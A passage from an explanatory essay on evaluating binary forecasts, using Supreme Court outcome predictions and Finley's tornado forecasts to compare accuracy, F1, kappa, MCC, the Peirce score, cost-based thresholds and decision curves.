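The model's 83% precision and 95% recall on reversals mostly reflect how common reversals are, since always forecasting "reverse" gives 73% precision and 100% recall. The model's skill is easier to see in the figures for affirmances, where the constant forecast has zero recall.

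Neither row alone gives a reader the full confusion matrix, but both rows with their case counts do. A reader can use the reversal row and its 41 cases to work out that the model mistook 8 affirmances for reversals, but not how many affirmances it identified correctly. With the affirmance row and its 15 cases, a reader can work out that the model identified 7 affirmances, missed 8 and mistook 2 reversals for affirmances, but not how many reversals it predicted correctly.

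Stiglitz's results for individual justices give precision and recall only for votes to reverse, so they can hide poor performance on votes to affirm. For Justice Neil Gorsuch, recall is 93% and precision is 66%. Combined with the accuracy of 70% on 53 votes, these figures imply that he voted to affirm 24 times and that the model correctly predicted only 10 of those votes.

Precision and recall also have to be read together, because a forecaster can get high precision by predicting an outcome only in the safest cases, or high recall by predicting it almost everywhere. A forecaster who predicted "affirm" only once in OT2024, in the safest case, could have had a precision of 100% while missing 14 of the 15 affirmances. One who predicted "affirm" in all 56 cases would have had a recall of 100% but a precision of only 27%.

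Both measures can be compared with random guessing. If someone assigned "affirm" to cases at random, precision would on average equal the base rate, 27%, and recall would on average equal the share of cases given that label. The model predicted "affirm" in 9 of 56 cases, or 16%, and seven of those predictions were correct. With nine random guesses, two or three would be correct on average.

### When one cell has no natural count

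Some forecasts don't produce a complete matrix. When the US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning, anyone can later check whether a tornado came. The absence of a warning implies a forecast of "no tornado", but there is no obvious way to count these implied forecasts. Counting one per county per day gives a very different total from counting one per town every ten minutes. Finley could count his because he made a forecast for each district on a fixed schedule, but his total of 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts still depends on that schedule and on how he drew the districts.

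Suppose a weather office issues 300 warnings. Tornadoes follow 75 of them, and another 25 tornadoes strike without warning. The numbers are invented, but their proportions are close to the national figures from the early 2000s. The table shows how the scores change with the number of "no tornado" cases.

| Cases without a tornado | Accuracy | False positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
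| 900 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 25% | 75% |
| 9,900 | 97.5% | 2.3% | 25% | 75% |
| 99,900 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 25% | 75% |

Dividing the map or the day more finely adds correct "no tornado" forecasts, which can make accuracy and the false positive rate look almost perfect. Precision and recall stay the same because neither uses those forecasts. The *critical success index* doesn't use them either. It is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, here 75/325, or 23%.

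The skill score relative to "never a tornado" also stays the same however many "no tornado" cases there are. The office made 250 errors and the constant forecast would have made 100, so the skill score is −150%. Like accuracy, though, it gives both kinds of error equal weight.

Researchers who need the false positive rate have to choose a count of true negatives. In 2004 the meteorologist Harold Brooks set aside the easy situations and assumed that a tornado occurs in one of every ten difficult ones, as in the first row of the table. The resulting rate depends on that assumption. If some difficult situations became easy over the years, the assumed ratio might no longer hold, and a comparison between years could mislead.

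Incomplete records can distort recall as well as accuracy. Weather offices tend to look hardest for tornadoes where they expected them, so the tornadoes missing from the records are mostly ones they didn't expect. This makes recall look higher than it was.

Supreme Court forecasts rarely have this problem, because the argued cases form a complete list. It can arise if a commentator names a few rulings likely to be affirmed and doesn't mention the rest. The scorer can still calculate precision and recall for affirmance, but to calculate accuracy, the scorer must assume that the commentator predicted reversal in every case left unmentioned.

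### Recognising a disguised constant forecast

A forecaster can predict the same outcome almost every time without intending to. The signs are recall near 100% for the dominant outcome, recall near zero for the rare one, and very few forecasts of the rare one. Stiglitz's main model clearly shows only the first sign. Its recall for affirmances, the rare outcome, is low at 47% but well above zero, and seven of its nine "affirm" forecasts were right.

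Stiglitz also trained a version without the oral argument data, to see how much the arguments helped. Its published precision and recall give this matrix:

| | Court affirmed | Court reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: affirm** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **Forecast: reverse** | 12 | 37 | 49 |
| **Total** | 15 | 41 | 56 |

This version came much closer to a constant forecast. It caught 90% of reversals but only 20% of affirmances. Three of its seven "affirm" forecasts were right, and seven cases picked at random would have included about two affirmances. Its accuracy was 71%, slightly below that of "always reverse". Stiglitz explains that with less information about each case, the model relied more on the fact that the Court usually reverses.

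The main model made a constant forecast in one subject area. For 16 cases about economic activity, Stiglitz reports 75% accuracy and, for reversals, 75% precision and 100% recall. Only one matrix fits these figures, and in it the model predicted "reverse" in all 16 cases, getting 12 reversals right and 4 affirmances wrong. For 12 cases about judicial power, the reversal figures look similar, with 90% precision and 100% recall, even though the model correctly predicted two of the three affirmances there and none in the economic cases.

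Stiglitz points out that defaulting to "reverse" when the evidence is weak is a sensible way to maximise accuracy. But users learn little from such a forecast. The underlying probabilities may still be informative, since a model will predict "reverse" whether it gives a case a 55% or a 95% chance of reversal.

These signs won't reveal every simple rule. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) found that much of the accuracy of four language models on individual votes reflected the justices' usual ideological alignment. A forecaster who relied only on that alignment could predict each outcome often, and the resulting matrix would look nothing like the one a constant forecast produces.

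## Comparing single-number scores: F1, balanced accuracy, correlation and skill scores

Confusion matrices can leave it unclear which of two forecasters is better. One may correctly predict more of the affirmances, while the other's "affirm" forecasts are more often right. A single-number score ranks them by combining the counts in a fixed formula, but a different formula may reverse the ranking. In the formulas below, $n$ is the total of the four counts, and the rare outcome is the positive class unless stated otherwise.

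### F1 and its averages

*F1* measures how well a forecaster finds one outcome without predicting it too often. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. In Stiglitz's OT2024 test, always predicting "affirm" gives 100% recall and 27% precision. The ordinary average is 0.63, but F1 is only 0.42. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 7 affirmances, missed 8 and wrongly predicted 2, so its F1 is 14/(14 + 8 + 2), or 0.58.

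The formula can also give more weight to either precision or recall. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) describes the common variants $F_2$, which favours recall, and $F_{0.5}$, which favours precision. The model scores 0.51 on $F_2$ and 0.69 on $F_{0.5}$ because its precision is higher than its recall.

F1 doesn't use the true negatives. This helps when nobody can count them, as with tornado warnings, but it makes the score depend heavily on the choice of positive class. If reversal is the positive class, the same model has an F1 of 0.89, and "always reverse" has 0.85. Cao, Chicco and Hoffman (2020), in *The MCC-F1 curve*, give the general formula for a forecast that always predicts the positive class. With $P$ cases in that class and $N$ outside it, F1 is $2P/(2P+N)$, which is close to 1 when the class is common.

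Many papers report an average of the two outcomes' F1 scores. *Macro F1* is the plain average, and *weighted F1* weights each outcome by its number of cases. Stiglitz's model has a macro F1 of 0.73 and a weighted F1 of 0.81. Weighted F1 has the same problem as accuracy. Finley's tornado forecasts have a weighted F1 of 0.971, lower than the 0.973 for always forecasting "no tornado", because 98% of the weight is on the cases without a tornado. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) also describes a *micro* average, which pools the counts for both outcomes and equals accuracy. An "F1" reported without further detail could therefore be any of five numbers: the F1 for either outcome, or the macro, weighted or micro average.

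### The replies to Finley

Gilbert, the geologist who criticised Finley's use of accuracy, first proposed the critical success index as a replacement:

$$\text{critical success index} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Finley scores 28/123, or 0.23. The index equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so it always ranks forecasters in the same order as F1.

Gilbert was not satisfied with it, Beh recounts, because some hits would happen by luck. If a forecaster scattered the same number of tornado forecasts at random, the expected number of hits would be

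$$e = \frac{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)}{n}$$

For Finley's 100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornadoes, $e$ is 1.8. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from the top and bottom of the index:

$$\text{Gilbert score} = \frac{TP-e}{TP+FP+FN-e}$$

This lowers Finley's score only slightly, to 0.22. Stiglitz's model loses more, falling from 0.41 to 0.31, because 2.4 of its 7 correct "affirm" forecasts would be expected by chance. CAWCR calls the corrected version the "Gilbert skill score", but Stephenson's *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (2000) uses that name for the uncorrected one.

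Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher and logician, answered Finley the same year with a thought experiment. Suppose an infallible witness answers some share of the questions, and an ignorant witness answers the rest by saying "tornado" at random at some fixed rate. When a tornado occurs, a correct forecast may come from either witness. When none occurs, a forecast of "tornado" can only be a bad guess. Subtracting the rate of bad guesses from recall leaves the infallible witness's share:

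$$\text{Peirce score} = \text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}$$

Finley's score is 0.549 − 0.026, or 0.52. His results are the same as if an infallible witness had answered 52% of the questions and an ignorant witness had answered the rest, with the ignorant witness saying "tornado" about 5% of the time.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the recall for the two outcomes. It gives the accuracy that the forecaster would have if the outcomes were evenly split and recall for each stayed the same. Recall for the dominant outcome is one minus the false positive rate, so

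$$\text{Peirce score} = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

The two scores carry the same information on different scales. Researchers in other fields have reinvented the Peirce score as Youden's index, informedness and the true skill statistic.

The *Heidke score* asks how much more accurate a forecaster is than someone who makes the same number of forecasts of each kind but assigns them to cases at random. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers call it *Cohen's kappa*, after a 1960 paper, although Doolittle had published the formula in 1888. If $A$ is accuracy and $A_c$ is the accuracy expected from the random assignment, then

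$$\kappa = \frac{A-A_c}{1-A_c} \qquad A_c = \frac{(TP+FN)(TP+FP)+(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}{n^2}$$

For Finley's forecasts, $A_c$ is 94.7%, so an accuracy of 96.6% gives a kappa of 0.36. The Gilbert score equals $\kappa/(2-\kappa)$, so it and kappa also rank forecasters in the same order.

Kappa is a skill score for accuracy with random forecasts as the baseline. Random forecasts are never more accurate than always forecasting the dominant outcome, and they are usually less accurate, so a positive kappa doesn't show that a forecast is more accurate than a constant one. Random forecasts would get 65.8% of Stiglitz's test cases right, whereas always forecasting "reverse" got 73.2%. The model's skill score is therefore 0.48 against random forecasts but only 0.33 against the constant forecast. Finley's forecasts score 0.36 against random forecasts and −0.86 against the constant forecast.

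The replies to Finley do fix one serious fault of accuracy. Stephenson worked out what would happen if Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and withdrawn about half of them. That would have thrown away information, yet accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%. The Peirce score would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.26, kappa from 0.36 to 0.26 and the critical success index from 0.23 to 0.16. (Stephenson's table gives Finley's original Heidke score as 0.365, but the formula gives 0.355.)

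### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between forecasts and outcomes when each is coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) takes its name from a 1975 paper on chemical structures, but Doolittle had proposed its square in 1885 as another way to score Finley's tornado forecasts. He multiplied the Peirce score by what is now called *markedness*, the share of "tornado" forecasts followed by a tornado minus the share of "no tornado" forecasts followed by one. The MCC is the square root of this product, with a minus sign if both factors are negative.

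Finley's MCC of 0.38 comes from a Peirce score of 0.52 and a markedness of 0.27. The MCC of Stiglitz's model is 0.50, from a Peirce score of 0.42 and a markedness of 0.61. Finley caught a larger share of the rare outcomes, but the model's forecasts of them were much more reliable.

For a constant forecast, the MCC formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the empty cells with a tiny number and let it approach zero, which gives an MCC of 0. The table uses that value.

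| Score | Stiglitz's model, OT2024 | "Always reverse" | Finley, 1884 | "Never a tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, rare outcome | 0.58 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| F1, dominant outcome | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Macro F1 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Critical success index | 0.41 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Peirce score | 0.42 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
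| Kappa (Heidke score) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Gilbert score | 0.31 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

Finley scores higher than Stiglitz's model on balanced accuracy and the Peirce score but lower on kappa, the Gilbert score and MCC. The main reason is that his false alarms hardly affect the Peirce score, which divides them by the 2,752 cases without a tornado. If he had issued twice as many false alarms, his precision would have dropped from 28% to 16%, kappa from 0.36 to 0.23 and MCC from 0.38 to 0.28, but the Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50. One extra hit raises the Peirce score as much as avoiding 54 false alarms. Stephenson considers this a weakness, though some users might accept that trade-off for tornadoes.

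### A high F1 from predicting the common outcome

Agrawal and colleagues trained four kinds of model to predict Supreme Court decisions from the text of the circuit court rulings under review, and tested them on later terms. They scored the models on F1 rather than accuracy, because always guessing the common outcome would be hard to beat on accuracy. The last row of this table is calculated from the share of rulings in their data that the Court reversed, 65.3%.

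| Forecaster | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63.5% | 0.77 |
| Gradient boosting (decision trees built in sequence) | 62.8% | 0.75 |
| Support vector machine (a dividing line between classes) | 61.7% | 0.71 |
| Word2Vec (a neural network using numerical word meanings) | 61.2% | 0.81 |
| "Always reverse" | 65.3% | 0.79 |

The model with the highest F1 was the least accurate of the four. Agrawal and colleagues thought this was because it predicted reversal in most cases, as its confusion matrix suggested. Its F1 was 0.81, but always predicting reversal gets about 0.79. The other three models score below that, and all four are less accurate than the constant forecast, assuming that the later terms had a similar share of reversals. If affirmance had been the positive class, always predicting reversal would have given an F1 of zero, and a model that rarely predicted affirmance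 would have scored little more.

The Word2Vec model's accuracy and F1 also can't both be right for the same set of forecasts. For a given accuracy $A$, F1 is highest, at $2A/(1+A)$, when every correct forecast is of the positive class. With 61.2% accuracy, the maximum is 0.76. Readers can use this limit to check any published pair of accuracy and F1.

Adding information about the judges and the cases raised the random forest's accuracy to 68.1%. This is about three percentage points better than always predicting a reversal, and it gives the random forest a skill score of 8%.

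In the circuit court task, the best model, a neural network, was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for "always affirm", so its skill score is only about 5%. The network's reported F1 of 0.75 can't be the F1 for either outcome alone if the test cases were split 78/22. It could be the average of the two outcomes' F1 scores, weighted by how common each outcome is. If so, "always affirm" would score 0.68, and the network correctly predicted only about a fifth of the reversals.

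Agrawal and colleagues also duplicated reversals to balance the data. If any duplicates ended up in the test set, the 78% baseline no longer applies, and the accuracy may be inflated because the model was trained on copies of test cases.

### High balanced accuracy with poor precision

Balanced accuracy can mislead in the opposite way, by looking high when most forecasts of the rare outcome are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases have the rare outcome, a base rate of 1%. A forecaster catches 90 of them but also wrongly predicts the rare outcome in 990 of the other 9,900 cases. Balanced accuracy is 90%, because the forecaster is right in 90% of the rare cases and 90% of the common ones, but only 90 of the 1,080 forecasts of the rare outcome, about 8%, are correct.

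| | Rare outcome | Dominant outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: rare** | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| **Forecast: dominant** | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90% for both outcomes, so balanced accuracy is 0.90 and the Peirce score is 0.80. Yet only 90 of the 1,080 forecasts of the rare outcome are right, a precision of 8%. The other scores are much lower, at 0.26 for MCC, 0.15 for F1 and 0.14 for kappa.

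Whether a balanced accuracy of 0.90 is misleading depends on what people do with the forecasts. Someone using them to choose cases for a closer look could skip 89% and still find nine-tenths of the rare outcomes. Someone who took drastic action after every positive forecast would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. If both outcomes were equally common, the same forecaster would have a precision of 90% and the same balanced accuracy, so users can't tell from balanced accuracy alone whether positive forecasts are usually right.

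### The dispute over MCC

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1. One of their invented examples has 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people. A classifier identifies 90 of the sick patients but also labels all 9 healthy people as sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03, which shows that the classifier can't tell the two groups apart. They give six examples of poor classifiers and argue that only MCC exposed the problem in all of them.

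The example is a weaker argument against F1 than it appears, because the positive class is the common one. Calling everyone sick would give an F1 of 0.953, slightly above the classifier's 0.947, so a reader who checked the constant forecast would see that the classifier had no skill. If "healthy" were the positive class, the classifier's F1 would be zero. In another of the paper's examples, where the classes are evenly split, the classifier's F1 of 0.66 is again just below the constant forecast's 0.67. MCC's advantage here is that it doesn't depend on which class is called positive and is zero for any constant forecast, so it is less likely to mislead a careless user.

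Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) made the same case against balanced accuracy in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. MCC is high only if precision and recall are high for both outcomes, whereas high balanced accuracy guarantees high recall for both but high precision for only one, as in the 1% example. Chicco and Jurman (2023) proposed MCC as the standard metric, even for models that produce probabilities, in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes MCC as often regarded as particularly informative for imbalanced data.

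Zhu (2020) disputes this in *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset*, reporting that MCC "deteriorates seriously" as the classes become uneven and concluding that it is unsuitable for such data. The next table shows the effect by keeping the recall and false positive rate of Stiglitz's model fixed and changing only the share of affirmances.

| Share of affirmances | Balanced accuracy | Peirce score | F1 | Kappa | MCC |
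|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 27% (OT2024) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

MCC changes little as the base rate drops from 50% to 27% but falls steeply below that. F1 and kappa fall even further. Baygin and colleagues checked 22 scores in the same way and found that 11 change with the base rate, including MCC, kappa and F1, while the other 11, including balanced accuracy and the Peirce score, don't.

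Chicco and colleagues accept that MCC depends on the base rate and give an example of how this can mislead. One classifier has 70% recall for both outcomes and an MCC of 0.4 on an evenly split dataset. Another has 80% recall for both but an MCC of only 0.3, because its dataset has a base rate of 5%. The second classifier is better and would have the higher MCC if both were tested on the same dataset. Chicco and colleagues therefore recommend the Peirce score for comparing results from different datasets.

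They still defend MCC for judging performance on a particular dataset, since its fall at low base rates reflects a real loss of precision. This seems right, and it makes Zhu's conclusion too broad. Forecasters scored on the same cases all face the same base rate, so none of them can get a higher MCC from being tested on an easier split.

Another objection applies even on a single set of cases. If $p$ is the base rate of the positive class and $q$ is the share of forecasts that name it, then

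$$\text{MCC} = \text{Peirce score} \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that MCC's denominator shrinks as a forecaster's predictions become more one-sided, which makes MCC larger. Suppose a forecaster had correctly predicted "affirm" in one of the 56 OT2024 cases and predicted "reverse" in the rest. The Peirce score would be 0.07, because 14 of the 15 affirmances were missed, but MCC would be 0.22. A random pick would be right 27% of the time. A second forecaster who correctly predicted 10 of the 15 affirmances but wrongly predicted 18 more would have a higher Peirce score, 0.23, but a lower MCC, 0.20. The paper favors scoring forecasts by the expected cost of their errors, which makes the choice between two such forecasters explicit.

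Chicco and colleagues also concede that MCC doesn't measure how far a forecaster is from guessing. They imagine students who copy a quarter, half or three-quarters of the answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. As in Peirce's thought experiment, the Peirce score equals the share of answers copied, whatever the mix of "yes" and "no", but MCC can differ from that share.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) gives an example in which adding errors raises MCC from 0 to 0.07. This can't happen in a binary forecast, because when MCC is zero or more, another false positive or false negative increases the denominator without increasing the numerator.

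MCC's reputation rests partly on the often-repeated statement that it is "generally regarded" as a balanced measure, which *Never mind the metrics* (2022) traced to anonymous edits on Wikipedia. Zhu set out to refute this statement. The arguments of Chicco and colleagues don't depend on it, but it helps explain why many researchers recommend MCC without saying what they want to measure. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) notes that researchers have not agreed on which score suits which situation.

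### Which score suits which purpose

Choosing a score is easier after deciding what it is for. Each score in this table needs a second figure alongside it, because readers cannot reconstruct the whole confusion matrix from a single number.

| Purpose | Suitable score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| See whether a forecast makes fewer errors than a simple rule | Skill score for accuracy | The baseline and its accuracy |
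| Judge how well a forecaster finds a rare outcome when true negatives can't be counted | F1 or critical success index for the rare outcome | Precision and recall |
| Give both outcomes equal weight, or compare forecasters tested at different base rates | Balanced accuracy or Peirce score | Precision for the rare outcome |
| Measure improvement over random forecasts with the same mix of predictions | Kappa (Heidke score) or Gilbert score | Skill score against the constant forecast |
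| Rank forecasters on the same cases when precision and recall matter for both outcomes | MCC | The base rate and the number of forecasts of each outcome |
| Average F1 over both outcomes | Macro F1 | The F1 for each outcome and the constant forecast's macro F1 |

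## Weighing errors that cost different amounts

Each of these scores weighs the two kinds of error by a fixed formula, but one kind may cost the people who act on a forecast far more than the other. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, studied 2,054 lawsuits in which the parties turned down settlement proposals and went on to arbitration or trial. According to a summary by the mediator Jeff Trueman, plaintiffs did worse than the proposal they had refused almost 60% of the time, and each error cost them about 40,000 dollars. Defendants did worse in only about 25% of cases, but each error cost them about 1.1 million dollars. Averaged over all cases, defendants lost roughly 275,000 dollars a case and plaintiffs 24,000, even though defendants made errors less often.

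### Who pays for each error in an appeal

Suppose a company has won 10 million dollars in the lower courts. The other side has taken the case to the Supreme Court and offers 2 million to settle before the decision. For simplicity, assume a reversal would leave the company with nothing and neither side has further legal fees.

If the company expects a reversal, it takes the 2 million. If the Court would have affirmed, the company loses 8 million, which is the cost of a missed affirmance, $C_{\text{miss}}$. If the company expects an affirmance, it refuses the offer. If the Court then reverses, the company loses the 2 million it was offered, which is the cost of a wrong "affirm" call, $C_{\text{false}}$.

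The same errors lead the other side to the opposite mistakes. If it wrongly expects a reversal, it refuses to settle for 2 million and ends up owing 10 million, so a missed affirmance costs it 8 million too. If it wrongly expects an affirmance, it pays 2 million it would not have owed. With identical forecasts and no other costs, the two sides would therefore never both gain from a settlement. They settle because their forecasts differ or because they want to avoid the expense and risk of continuing the case. In an example from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, both sides would prefer any figure between 40,000 and 50,000 dollars to a trial. The Center calls this range the "bargaining span".

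Lawyers often reason from the base rate alone. According to JAMS (2013), a mediation company, parties that won at trial resist settling because California's appellate courts affirm about 80% of civil judgments and the Ninth Circuit about 85%. Advocate Magazine's *Effective appellate mediation* suggests discounting a judgment by the general reversal rate of 15–20%, which would make a $10 million judgment worth $8 million to $8.5 million. At the Supreme Court, using the 27% affirmance rate in Stiglitz's OT2024 test, the same method would value it at $2.7 million.

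### From costs to a threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the Court will affirm. Predicting "affirm" is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Predicting "reverse" is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. If correct predictions cost nothing, "affirm" is the cheaper prediction when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ is less than $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, which rearranges to

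$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The right-hand side is the *threshold*, the probability above which a forecaster should predict the positive class. In the settlement example, it equals the offer divided by the judgment.

| Offer on a 10-million-dollar judgment | $C_{\text{false}} : C_{\text{miss}}$ | Predict "affirm" above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1:1 | 50% |
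| 2 million | 1:4 | 20% |
| 8 million | 4:1 | 80% |

If the offer is 2 million and the chance of affirmance is 25%, the company should act as if the Court will affirm, even though reversal is three times as likely. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the Court affirms in about a quarter of the cases where the forecast chance of affirmance is 25%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general form that allows correct predictions to have costs too. If $c_{TP}$, $c_{FP}$, $c_{TN}$ and $c_{FN}$ are the costs of the four possible results, the threshold is

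$$\frac{c_{FP} - c_{TN}}{(c_{FP} - c_{TN}) + (c_{FN} - c_{TP})}$$

Elkan requires each error to cost more than the correct prediction in the same situation. If this fails for one of the errors, the same prediction is best in every case and nobody needs a forecast. Doubling all four costs, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the threshold. A user therefore needs only the ratio of the two differences between the cost of an error and the cost of the correct prediction.

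The general form is useful because a reversal rarely leaves the party that won at trial with nothing. Plaintiff Magazine's *Appellate mediation* notes that an appeals court may order a new trial instead of entering judgment for the defendant. ADR Services' *Appellate Mediation* (2016) describes a case in which the plaintiff would have a 60% chance of winning 300,000 to 500,000 dollars at a retrial, so the claim would still be worth about 240,000 dollars after a reversal. If the company in the example would still have a claim worth 2 million after a reversal, refusing an offer of 5 million would risk only 3 million. Its threshold would fall from 50% to 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%.

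Costs can also vary from case to case, and the threshold varies with them. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank that approves a purchase loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. Elkan values refusing a fraudulent purchase at a gain of 20 dollars, and refusing a legitimate one at a loss of 20 dollars because it annoys the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a 100-dollar purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a 1,000-dollar purchase when that probability exceeds about 4%.

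Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used set of German credit data comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so Elkan argues that both refusals should have the same cost. If a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default loses it 5, a bank with one customer of each of the four kinds ends up 8 units worse off than a bank with four customers who all repay, yet the published costs differ by only 6.

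The settlement costs above are also measured against the best decision in hindsight. This doesn't change the threshold or the difference in cost between two forecasters scored on the same cases, but it means the totals aren't cash losses and can't be fairly compared across different sets of cases.

Developers sometimes try to build costs into a model by changing the mix of outcomes in its training data. Under Elkan's formula, a developer who wants a method with a 50% threshold to behave as if it used 20% would keep only a quarter of the negative cases. Elkan argues that changing the mix has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and then applying the desired threshold to the model's probabilities.

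### What the OT2024 forecasts cost

In the OT2024 test, Stiglitz's model missed 8 affirmances and made 2 wrong "affirm" calls. "Always reverse" missed all 15 affirmances, and "always affirm" made 41 wrong calls. Their total costs are therefore

- $8\,C_{\text{miss}} + 2\,C_{\text{false}}$ for the model,
- $15\,C_{\text{miss}}$ for "always reverse", and
- $41\,C_{\text{false}}$ for "always affirm".

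In this table, the cheaper error costs one unit. The last column is a skill score for cost, measured against the cheaper of the two constant forecasts.

| Relative costs | Model | "Always reverse" | "Always affirm" | Model's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost the same | 10 | 15 | 41 | 33% |
| A miss costs 4 times a wrong call | 34 | 60 | 41 | 17% |
| A wrong call costs 4 times a miss | 16 | 15 | 164 | −7% |

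Compared with "always reverse", the model catches 7 more affirmances but makes 2 more wrong calls, so it is better unless a wrong call is more than 3.5 times as bad as a miss. Compared with "always affirm", it makes 39 fewer wrong calls but has 8 more misses, so it is better unless a miss is more than about 4.9 times as bad as a wrong call.

These limits correspond to thresholds of 78% and 17%, which are also the shares of affirmances among the model's "affirm" and "reverse" forecasts. They match because a forecast is worth following only if it can move the probability of affirmance across the user's threshold. In the settlement example, the company should follow the model when the offer is between about 1.7 and 7.8 million. It should refuse a lower offer even if the model predicts "reverse", because a 17% chance of 10 million is worth more, and accept a higher one even if the model predicts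 "affirm".

These totals are for the model's published yes-or-no forecasts. A litigant who had the underlying probabilities could apply their own threshold instead. If the probabilities were well calibrated, this would on average cost no more than following the published forecasts, and often less.

Each of the three forecasts has the lowest total cost at some ratio, so no ranking of them holds at every ratio. One forecaster can be ranked above another without knowing the costs only if it makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other. The version of Stiglitz's model without oral argument data missed 12 affirmances and made 4 wrong "affirm" calls, so the main model has a lower total cost at any ratio. But "always reverse" never makes a wrong "affirm" call and "always affirm" never misses an affirmance, so only a perfect forecaster could beat both at every ratio.

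The same calculation shows the limits of Gilbert's objection to Finley. Finley caught 28 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms, so his forecasts did less total harm than always forecasting "no tornado" if a missed tornado was more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. They did less harm than always forecasting "tornado" unless a miss was more than about 117 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Net benefit and decision curves

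Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, developed a way to include consequences when evaluating medical prediction models without collecting additional data. They use the threshold $t$ twice, first to turn probabilities into forecasts and then to weigh the false positives. With $n$ cases,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor equals $C_{\text{false}}/C_{\text{miss}}$ and converts false positives into units of true positives. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares it to the exchange rate a wine importer uses to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

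At a threshold of 20%, a wrong "affirm" call costs a quarter as much as a missed affirmance. The model's net benefit is then

$$\frac{7}{56} - \frac{2}{56} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.116$$

This is as good as correctly predicting 11.6 affirmances in every 100 cases with no wrong "affirm" predictions. "Always affirm" has a net benefit of 0.085, and "always reverse" has zero because it has neither true nor false positives. At a threshold of 80%, the model's net benefit is −0.018, so "always reverse" is better.

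Net benefit is the average saving per case over "always reverse", with the cost of one miss as the unit, so it always ranks the forecasts in the same order as total cost. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to Peirce, who multiplied true positives by a "profit" and false positives by a "loss". His formula also comes from his reply to Finley.

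A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, with extra lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with an invented study of men whose blood tests suggest possible prostate cancer. About 10% have a high-grade cancer, and a biopsy would find it. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues stop the curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

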